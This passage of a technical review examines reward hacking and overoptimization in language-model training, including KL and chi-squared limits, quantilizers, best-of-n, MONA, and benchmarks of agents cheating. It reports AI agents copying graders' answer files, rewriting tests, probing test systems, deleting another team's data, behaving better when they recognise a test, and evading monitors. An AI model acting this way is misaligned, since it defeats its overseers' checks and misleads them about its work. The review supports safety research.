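The problem also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard for such methods and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted them too.

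### How much search the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but the improvement followed no simple formula. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a formula in which, with M comparisons and a divergence limit of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and ln M.

The argument assumes that the true values of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. A policy within K nats of the base can then gain at most √(2K) standard deviations. The amount of data also limits the gain. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the agent knows nothing about the rest, so it can do no better than pick the best of those 2M, which on average is at most about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the mean. Once K is well past ln M, further search brings no more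 improvement.

To test this, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). They ran best-of-n with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so it is more certain that the growth is slow than that it follows either exact form. Under the theoretical law, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the divergence a developer can usefully allow and raises the gain by about 40%.

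The evaluator in the proof scores each answer at its correct expected value given the comparisons, so the average true value of the answers the agent picks equals their average score, however strongly the agent searches. Too much search is then wasted but harmless, and the curve of true value flattens instead of falling. Real curves fall because real evaluators give high scores to answers they have little evidence about.

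### Stopping near the peak

If the curve rises and then falls, a developer could stop optimizing at the peak. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study how to find that peak for methods that draw several answers and select among them. Their main theorem is that the expected true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call this the "inevitability" of reward hacking, which is an overstatement because the true reward can also rise throughout.

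In the three-action example, true value rises to a single peak and then falls as best-of-n uses more draws. It is 5.19 with one draw, 5.88 with ten, and −2.3 with a hundred, while modeled approval rises the whole way.

The theorem, though, is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose the example had a fourth action that people take once in a million decisions, with the highest rating and a true value of 1,000. Best-of-n would improve up to about ten draws, then become disastrous, then recover when n reached the hundreds of thousands. A single peak does follow if true value rises with the score up to some point and then falls, which is the case people usually worry about.

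Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores and calculates where the true score peaks. It can set n or a "temperature" that makes the choice among n answers partly random. It also works with their variant of best-of-n, which draws a random number of answers and has only one setting to tune. If proxy scores are uniformly distributed, this variant comes within 0.007 nats of the most efficient possible trade-off between score and divergence.

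This tuning can fail because the sample of true scores may miss rare exploits. A developer who checks 500 actions in the three-action example has a 61% chance of seeing no exploit. The ratings then look perfect, and the developer would calculate that more draws are always better. Tuning works for errors common enough to appear in the sample, which a developer could also find and correct.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n can fall further short of the best policy as n grows, even if the evaluator's average error stays the same. More draws can reach rarer answers, and rarer answers can be more badly misjudged without affecting the average. Let ε be the evaluator's root-mean-square error on the base model's answers. If all of that error falls on one answer with a probability of 3/n, the evaluator is wrong about that answer by ε × √(n/3),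 and n draws will include it at least 95% of the time. In the cases they construct, best-of-n falls short of the best policy by at least about 0.17 × ε × √n. With an ε of 0.01, the shortfall is at least about 0.017 for a hundred draws and 0.17 for ten thousand.

### The same search with more cautious scores

A developer can also keep n fixed and change the scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers. It trains a second, smaller network on ordinary answers from the language model to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. The network predicts accurately on ordinary answers but poorly on strange ones, and the size of its error becomes a penalty on the score. This is known as *pessimism* because it treats unfamiliar answers as worse than their original scores suggest.

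The tests used reasoning problems with known answers, so the true value was whether the selected answer was correct. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, generated up to 512 answers to each problem. "Peak" is the highest accuracy at any number of draws.

| Problems | Scores used | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% |
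| | Reward model with penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| | Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | Reward model | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| | Reward model with penalty | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| | Penalty alone | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | Reward model | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| | Reward model with penalty | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| | Penalty alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |

At 512 draws, changing the scores recovered nearly ten points on the school problems without reducing the search, more than a developer could have gained by stopping the original search at its peak. But on the other two sets, the best results came from ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer. The second network was trained only on school mathematics, so the reward model may have been of little use on those problems, and the penalty may have helped mainly by overriding it.

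Pessimism also partly acts as a limit on search, because an agent that marks down unfamiliar answers tends to stay near what the base model usually writes. But it can still choose a rare answer that looks familiar to the evaluator, whereas a general limit on divergence discourages all rare answers.

Another common remedy is to average the scores of several reward models. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that as the number of models grows, optimizing the average approaches the result of optimizing their shared expectation. Errors that differ from model to model shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models, but averaging doesn't remove errors the models share, and reward models built from the same base model tend to share many.

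### The same divergence, spent differently

A limit on search can take several forms, and agents with equal KL divergence can behave very differently. Under the usual KL penalty, an agent with action probabilities P and base distribution B maximizes its expected score minus β times its KL divergence from B, where β is a number the developer chooses. The best policy has a simple formula:

1. Define P\*(a) = B(a) × exp(s(a)/β) / Z, where s(a) is the score of action a and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
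2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives s(a) = β × ln[P\*(a)/B(a)] + β × ln Z.
3. Substituting this for the score, the quantity the agent maximizes becomes β × ln Z − β × KL(P relative to P\*).
4. The first term doesn't depend on P. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best choice is P = P\*.

A fixed limit on divergence leads to the same formula, with β just small enough to use up the limit. The agent multiplies each action's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If an evaluator overrates an action by 2 points, the error makes that factor 7.4 times as large when β is 1 and 55 times as large when β is 0.5. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that the loss from using an imperfect score depends on the exponential of the error divided by β.

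The quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. In the three-action example, a maximizer limited to 2.30 nats has a β of about 0.64. Best-of-50 happens to have the same divergence.

| Agent, at 2.30 nats | How often it takes the exploit | Expected modeled approval | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 8.02 | 6.92 |
| Best-of-50 | 4.9% | 8.08 | 2.71 |
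| KL-limited maximizer | 17.7% | 8.17 | −11.35 |

Ranking the designs by modeled approval gives the reverse of their ranking by true value. The KL-limited maximizer makes the exploit 177 times as likely as a person would, compared with ten times for the quantilizer, and gains only 0.15 points of extra approval. Even at the best β, about 4.5, the maximizer's true value is about 5.24, barely above the imitator's 5.19.

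Real training may fall well short of this ideal maximizer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest score achievable at each divergence on two tasks, writing summaries and giving safe answers. Best-of-n came close to that limit throughout, but at the highest divergences it needed almost 10,000 draws per request. Three standard training methods scored much lower at the same divergence. This inefficiency may accidentally protect against some exploitation, but the protection will shrink as the methods improve.

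### When errors have heavy tails

KL divergence counts only the logarithm of how much likelier an action has become, so an agent can exploit large enough errors in the score while adding almost no divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this happens when errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error grows.

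For example, suppose the chance that an answer is overrated by more than t points is 1/t². One answer in a trillion is then overrated by more than a million points. An agent could give such answers once in every thousand replies and imitate the base model the rest of the time. Its KL divergence from the base model would be about 0.02 nats, and its average score would rise by at least 1,000 points. If it instead gave answers overrated by a billion points once in every ten thousand replies, the divergence would be only 0.003 nats and the average score would rise by 100,000 points. By continuing this pattern, the agent can raise its score without limit while the divergence shrinks toward zero.

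Meanwhile, if the overrated answers are of ordinary quality, the agent's answers are on average no better than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. The result is catastrophic for usefulness because all the optimization is wasted, but it need not involve any harm.

The trick fails when errors are *light-tailed*, such as normally distributed ones. A one-in-a-trillion normal error is only about seven standard deviations above average, so choosing it once in a thousand replies raises the average error by just 0.007 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, weakening the KL penalty allows the true value to rise as high as one likes. They also searched for the highest-scoring outputs of existing reward models and found results consistent with light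 tails, but warned that future sources of reward might differ.

That is only partly reassuring for modeled approval. A rating on a fixed scale can't be heavy-tailed, because it can't exceed the top of the scale. But the positive result also requires that errors be unrelated to true value. In the three-action example, every error is bounded, so the tails are light. The KL-limited maximizer still ends up at −11, because the one overrated action is also the worst.

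### A limit that counts the factor itself

*Chi-squared divergence* averages the factor by which the agent has made each of its actions more likely, then subtracts 1, whereas KL divergence averages the factor's logarithm. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes every action it takes ten times as likely, so its chi-squared divergence is 9. The KL-limited maximizer's is 36, and nearly all of that comes from the exploit.

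The difference grows as exploits become rarer. The table shows an agent's highest possible probability of taking an exploit under three limits that the quantilizer with q = 0.1 just satisfies.

| Exploit's probability under the base distribution | No action more than 10 times likelier | Chi-squared divergence at most 9 | KL divergence at most 2.30 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 1% | 9.6% | 43% |
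| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.3% | 20% |
| One in a billion | 0.000001% | 0.009% | 13% |

Making an exploit a million times rarer gives almost complete protection under the first two limits, but reduces the risk by less than a factor of four under the KL limit.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use chi-squared divergence to guarantee true reward. They assume that the score and the true reward have a positive correlation r when the base policy acts, that both have finite variance, and that the agent does nothing the base policy never does. The reasoning for a single decision is short:

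1. Measure both quantities in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The score then equals r times the true reward, plus √(1 − r²) times an error that averages zero, has a standard deviation of 1, and is uncorrelated with the true reward.
2. When the agent changes the probabilities, the average of that error can move by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard limit on the average of a product.
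3. The true reward therefore rises by at least (1/r) × [rise in score − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)].

For tasks with many steps, the divergence compares how often the two policies visit each situation and take each action there.

In the three-action example, r is only 0.098, because one very bad action accounts for most of the variation in true value. The formula guarantees the quantilizer a true value of at least 5.45, and it actually gets 6.92. For the KL-limited maximizer, the formula guarantees only that the true value is at least −94. A maximizer limited to a chi-squared divergence of 9 chooses the exploit 1.7% of the time and gets a true value of 6.21, not far below the quantilizer's.

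The guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of r. If a developer checks 500 actions and sees no exploit, the measured correlation is exactly 1, and the formula implies that optimization carries no risk. A quantilizer's bound doesn't need r, though it has its own requirements about hidden benefits. Chi-squared limits also keep the agent from becoming vastly more likely than the base policy to take any particular action, so they suit tasks that the base policy can already do reasonably often.

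### Holding strength fixed

Exploitation requires both a wrong rating from the modeled human and a search that finds it, so optimization strength doesn't account for a fixed share of exploitation. An experimenter can still hold strength fixed and measure how much other changes affect exploitation.

At equal optimization strength, the form of the limit and the penalty for unfamiliar answers both made a large difference. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger proxy also yields better answers than a smaller one at a given n.

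Results from reinforcement learning are less tidy. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a loophole that earned reward without solving them. Their method first trains the model briefly on correct solutions, identifies the main directions in which its parameters change, and restricts later training to those directions. With the same KL penalty and number of steps, true reward after two passes through the data had fallen to 0.00 under ordinary training and was 0.51 to 0.53 under the restricted versions.

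However, runs with the same settings can still differ in how strongly they optimize. Ordinary training reached a proxy reward of about 0.9 within 50 steps, while the most restricted version hadn't reached it after 400, so some of the benefit may come from slower optimization. But the restricted versions kept a true reward slightly above 0.505, the highest that ordinary training ever reached, so they weren't just stopping before the model learned anything.

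Another method changes what the model learns from its exploits. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) use a monitor to flag cheating during training. Penalizing the flagged attempts can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, so the researchers instead let those attempts change only a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In small models with simple monitors, this also removed cheating that the monitor hadn't detected, and the models still learned the task. The result fits coauthor Alex Turner's view that the agent's aims matter more than the strength of the evaluator, since the method didn't fix the flaws in the reward function or the monitor.

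### Cheating rates in heavily trained models

Developers now train agents much harder than any of these experiments did, and several groups have measured how often the resulting agents cheat. These tests use programs, hidden checks and automated reviewers as evaluators, not models of a person's approval, so the findings are about how training affects exploitation in general.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of optimization strength. It gave 13 models multi-step computer tasks with shortcuts available. In one case, an agent that was supposed to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records instead found and copied a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share the same architecture and initial training. V3, which then learned mainly from examples, exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of runs.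 R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, did so in 13.9%, and the gap appeared in all four families of tasks. Reinforcement learning is the likely cause, but the comparison doesn't prove it because the two models differ in all their later training.

The same study shows how much the evaluator contributes. Thaman closed off some of the shortcuts without changing the models, for example by removing the grader's files from the agent's reach. Exploits fell by 87.7%, from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, and the agents completed just as many tasks. But some models that had almost never cheated began to do so on harder versions of the tasks.

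Instructions have a large effect too. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Strict rules against cheating, with a warning that it meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5% without retraining. But four models cheated more under such warnings, and some cheating shifted from looking up solutions online to probing the test system.

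The widest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest figure, 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. One agent, asked to free space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was using.

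GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available, yet it cheats least, which we wouldn't expect if heavy optimization led to exploitation regardless of anything else. The range of cheating rates, from 0.8% to 62.8%, suggests that the tasks, evaluators and safeguards developers use in training matter at least as much as the amount of training. But nobody controlled for training strength, and developers don't publish it in a form that allows a comparison. Astra's low rate might come from better evaluators, training aimed specifically at cheating, or less optimization pressure on the kinds of task that Gray Swan chose.

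A low cheating rate in a test may also not carry over to ordinary use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment built to tempt models into cheating, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same opening line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The finding comes from a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it tentative. If it holds more widely, some of the lowest cheating rates measure how well a model recognizes a test.

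## What usefulness is lost by staying close to human behavior?

An agent that stays close to human behavior rarely does anything that people rarely do, including their best work. Suppose a mathematician would have the right idea for a proof once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes every action at most ten times more likely, so it has the idea at most once in 100,000 attempts. As with the Sudoku puzzle, the quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to have the idea reliably, which makes the bound a million times looser than for imitation.

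This agent can cause disasters up to a million times as often as people do, and whether that is acceptable depends on how rarely people cause them. If people cause a disaster once in a trillion decisions, the agent causes one at most once in a million, but if people cause one once in a billion, the agent's limit is once in a thousand. Nobody can tell from a record of human behavior which of these rates is the true one. A KL limit has the same problem. Always taking an action that a person would take one time in a million uses ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats, of KL divergence, and 20 nats were enough for Cohen and colleagues' simulated teachers to learn to say nothing.

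### Ways to raise the ceiling

One remedy is to imitate a person who has an AI assistant. If the assistant helps the mathematician find the idea once in ten attempts, q = 0.1 is enough to find it every time. But the assistant may also make exploits more likely. If it makes good ideas and exploits both 100,000 times more likely, an exploit that the person would choose once in a billion decisions becomes one in 10,000, and the quantilizer can raise that to as much as one in a thousand. A quantilizer based on the unaided person, with q at one in a million, would have the same limit. Assistance helps only if it increases the probability of good ideas by a larger factor than that of exploits, and an assisted person has no long safety record to show whether this is true.

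Iterated amplification repeats the process, using imitations of the assisted person as the next assistants. If this works, each round enables the group to routinely come up with harder ideas.

Byrnes thinks such a group would be too weak to matter. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he argues that a model can imitate what a person knows but not how the person learns. His example is a deep Q network, a game-playing system that improves by repeatedly changing its own parameters. He imagines training a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict the system's moves as the system goes from beginner to expert. Byrnes expects the transformer to copy the play it saw but not to keep improving as the original would. The transformer's parameters are fixed after training, so it would have to simulate millions of parameter changes within its temporary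 calculations. An ideal learner that considers every possible program could do this, but he doubts that any practical transformer could.

The same would be true of an imitated person. A model might imitate someone as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying a new subject, but not the learning in between. People sealed in a building for a century would found new sciences because they would change as they learned, while imitations of them would have only the notes they had written. Byrnes predicts, though nobody has tested it, that a language model trained on text with all linear algebra removed could not make progress in the subject from a textbook, however long it reasoned, because each sentence would rely on concepts the model had never absorbed.

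One commenter replied that a model can write down an insight in words suited to itself and start later calculations from there. The commenter agreed that current models do this badly but thought further scaling might fix it. Others blamed the transformer's design rather than imitation. One of them trained a small network with a persistent memory to imitate a simple learning algorithm for 50 steps, and it kept learning until step 100. Although this is a toy result, it shows that the difficulty isn't inherent in imitation.

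Byrnes accepts that developers may find a way to let models keep learning, but he says the improvement would then come from the added learning algorithm, not from imitation. This also matters for safety, because a record of what people did is little help in predicting what an agent will do after years of learning on its own.

Another way to get past the ceiling is to limit how far the agent can depart from human behavior at each step, instead of over the whole plan. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and a person has an even chance of choosing correctly at each one. The person completes the solution about once in a million attempts, while an agent allowed to double the probability of the correct choice at each step completes it every time.

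Repeated selection could also make a harmful sequence of ordinary steps a million times more likely. But the limit does protect against harm that requires one very unusual step. If people take a dangerous step at most once in a billion opportunities, the chance that the agent takes it at any point in the plan is at most 40 in a billion. Small steps are therefore better suited to tasks where a disaster would require a conspicuous act, such as deleting a database, than to tasks where it could build up gradually.

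### Why recent training recipes drop the KL penalty

Developers have mostly used the KL penalty to keep training stable, and many have now stopped using it. A lecture by Nathan Lambert, who wrote the textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, traces the change. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, describes these recipes:

| Recipe | Penalty for diverging from a reference model |
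|---|---|
| Early language-model training on human feedback (2019) | Adjusted throughout training to hold a target divergence |
| Open-instruct, a public training codebase | Small and fixed |
| A reasoning run on OLMo-2-7B | None |
| GLM-5 (2026) | Removed to speed up improvement |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | None, and no reference model |
| TMax, for agents that work in a computer terminal (2026) | Tested, then set to zero |

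The TMax team measured the trade-off. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team dropped it.

Developers can do without the penalty mainly because rewards can now come from programs that check mathematical answers or run tests on code. Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to overoptimization than learned reward models, but it can still happen, as when models rewrote their own tests in Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles. A recipe that is safe with a reliable checker may also be unsafe with a model of a person's approval, because that model is a learned evaluator, like the older reward models.

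Long tasks have led to a different kind of limit on training. One copy of the model writes the attempts while another learns from them, and differences between the two can make training unstable. In TMax, this instability did not appear in tasks under five turns and grew once a task took more than ten. Recent recipes therefore exclude the parts of an attempt on which the two copies differ too much. This keeps each update sound, but it only compares the model with a recent version of itself, so the model can still move steadily away from human behavior.

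The LessWrong post *How load-bearing is KL divergence from a known-good base* considers whether such limits have made AI systems safer. It notes that game-playing systems of the 2010s often found bizarre ways to score well and that language models seem to do so less, possibly because training methods increasingly avoid large changes in behavior. Under such methods, a model trained to carry someone's mother out of a burning building is unlikely to blow up the building to get her out, unless something similar has worked before. But most of the methods the post reviews limit the change in each update, not the total change. The post adds that these methods limit changes in actions, while safety requires limiting changes in *outcomes*.

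A reply to the post doubts that the penalty affects long-term plans at all. The commenter thinks it works sentence by sentence, so a model can write "long beautiful paragraphs" that lead naturally to blatant cheating. This is only an intuition, but it is consistent with how small steps add up. If the commenter is right, developers lost less protection by dropping the penalty than its resemblance to a quantilizer suggests.

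### How far models move without a penalty

Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its starting point even when nothing penalizes divergence. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They compared supervised training on examples with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success. At the same performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had diverged less from the starting models and kept more of their earlier skills.

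The divergence predicted how much a model forgot, whichever method had trained it. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. When the researchers constructed training examples that kept the divergence as small as possible, models trained on them with supervised learning forgot even less than models trained with reinforcement learning. Keeping the divergence small protected the old skills, and reinforcement learning keeps it small because the model learns from its own attempts.

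Shenfeld and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that this kind of training finds the successful policy nearest to the starting model. If each answer is either right or wrong, that policy keeps the right answers in their original proportions and removes the wrong ones. This makes it a quantilizer, with q equal to the starting model's success rate.

The ceiling therefore returns on hard problems. Suppose the checker also accepts a cheat that the starting model uses in 0.2% of attempts. If the starting model solves the problem honestly in 20% of attempts, ideal training produces a model that cheats about 1% of the time. If it solves the problem honestly in only 0.1% of attempts, the trained model cheats about 67% of the time. Staying as close as possible to the starting model does not prevent this, because the starting model already cheats twice as often as it solves the problem honestly.

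### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or select them?

If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the trained model can solve only problems that the original model already solves occasionally. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as attempts increased. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

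Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. The researchers read the original model's correct answers to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found valid reasoning for 24. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern in a test of a 14-billion-parameter model; the test cost about three dollars. Training raised the success rate on a single attempt by 2.1 percentage points, but with 64 attempts per problem, the original model solved more problems.

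These results would make current training a fairly mild form of selection. If a model solves a problem about once in 256 attempts, solving it every time requires making correct answers 256 times as likely, which takes about 5.5 nats.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why training gets stuck. A common method samples a group of attempts at each problem, then trains the model to make the better-than-average ones more likely. If every attempt fails, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. With groups of 16, a solution that appears once in a million attempts would turn up in about one group in 62,500.

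Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. Cai and colleagues then added a stronger model's worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what each model could do, trained again, and repeated this for three rounds. Pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above that of the original models. A few examples had made new solutions common enough for training to reinforce. This is a practical way to extend what a model can solve, but it requires a teacher that can already solve problems beyond the model's limit.

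Getting past the ceiling without a teacher seems to depend on a model's ability to combine skills it already has. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tested this on arithmetic puzzles. The training data left out every puzzle whose solution followed a certain pattern, but the model still learned to use the pattern. Before reinforcement learning, the model could write the pattern, but almost never did so on a puzzle that called for it, even with 512 times as many attempts as it had in training. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning also produced new combinations when a model had already mastered the component skills. When it hadn't, the model from before reinforcement learning matched the trained model within 32 attempts.

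Other experiments found that having the component skills was not enough for models to learn to combine them. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) started with models that had learned only one-step programming tasks. After reinforcement learning, they solved at most 1% of two-step tasks in 64 attempts. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that models shown two-part problems could learn to solve problems with three to five parts, but models that had seen only the separate parts did not improve.

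*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. In experiments on three small models, training failed when a model never produced a complete solution, even if it could perform every step reliably. After training on a modest number of worked examples, the models occasionally produced complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then improved on them substantially. On this account, training can extend what a model does as long as some attempts succeed, and each extension brings harder solutions within reach. An online commenter adds, in *ProRL is a pretty hard counter*, that nothing prevents reinforcement learning from creating new behavior, but few developers apply enough of it.

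Most of these models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters and received far less training than the leading systems do. The studies are good evidence that limited training mostly selects from what a model can already do, but weak evidence about how far the largest training runs can go. Moving past the ceiling gradually also raises a safety concern, because repeated mild selection turned into strong selection in the same way.

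### What MONA costs

Limiting an agent to what people would *approve* can lose less usefulness than limiting it to what they would *do*. Someone may immediately recognize a good step that they would suggest only once in a million attempts. MONA trains an agent on an overseer's approval of each step, so the agent can learn to use such steps.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA does at least as well as an expert whose judgment supplies the approval, measured by the reward the agent receives. Suppose the approval score for an action is how well the expert expects to do from then on. The agent can always choose the expert's own action, so it departs from that only for an action that scores at least as high. If the overseer could predict the future perfectly, the agent would be optimal. But MONA cannot easily learn a move like AlphaGo's "Move 37", which expert Go players at first took for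 a blunder.

In the loan experiment, the agent trained with MONA gave up any reward between 0.4 and the maximum of 1, which an agent could earn only through discrimination that the designers didn't want. In the programming experiment, it earned a lower training reward but wrote better programs. Neither experiment measures the most important loss, which is the loss of excellent strategies that the overseer can't appreciate, because neither environment contained one.

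The grid experiment simulated poor foresight by adding random errors to the approval scores, which made fully short-sighted agents complete the task less reliably. Letting an agent plan further ahead restored its performance, but planning too far ahead led it to cheat by blocking the camera. Even with large errors, some planning distance gave good results without cheating. A developer would have to find that distance without knowing what the cheating would look like.

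Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They expected people to notice and correct most cheating in time, and advised developers to improve monitoring first. They thought MONA would be worth the lost usefulness when developers could trust neither their evaluation of results nor their ability to detect bad behavior, especially if models became able to copy themselves. It might be worth using sooner for a property so important that even rare, hidden failures were unacceptable. They compared training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria. For example, an agent punished when a scanner finds malicious code might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

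They also explain that they did not rely on closeness to human behavior because an agent's divergence from its starting model has no direct connection to how dangerous, surprising, or hard to supervise an action is. For example, a harmless new proof can be further from ordinary behavior than a familiar kind of fraud.

### What mathematics shows

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades. If 10,000 independent attempts at a problem have failed, the chance of success per attempt is probably below 3 in 10,000. An agent limited to being at most ten times as likely as a human to produce a solution would then succeed in no more than 3 attempts in 1,000. On problems like these, an agent that stays close to what any one mathematician would do loses most of its usefulness.

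A commenter on *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* mentions that GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, solved an open problem from FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. The solution alone doesn't show how often the model would have found it before reinforcement learning. A model trained on most of published mathematics might already have been likely to produce a solution that every specialist would consider unlikely. A new proof also doesn't settle Byrnes's doubt that language models can invent new concepts, since the proof may combine known ideas in a way nobody had tried, as the puzzle-solving models did on a small scale.

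In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a commenter cited a newly published system whose progress looked like that of human mathematicians. Byrnes pointed out that the system relied on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to decide whether each proof was valid. With such a checker, more search carries little risk of a convincing but false proof, provided the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. The system can try ideas that no person would have and keep only those that work.

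This is a strong reason to let an agent depart from human behavior when a reliable program can check the result. It doesn't apply to an agent that maximizes modeled approval, because no program can check whether a person would still approve of a plan once they understood it.
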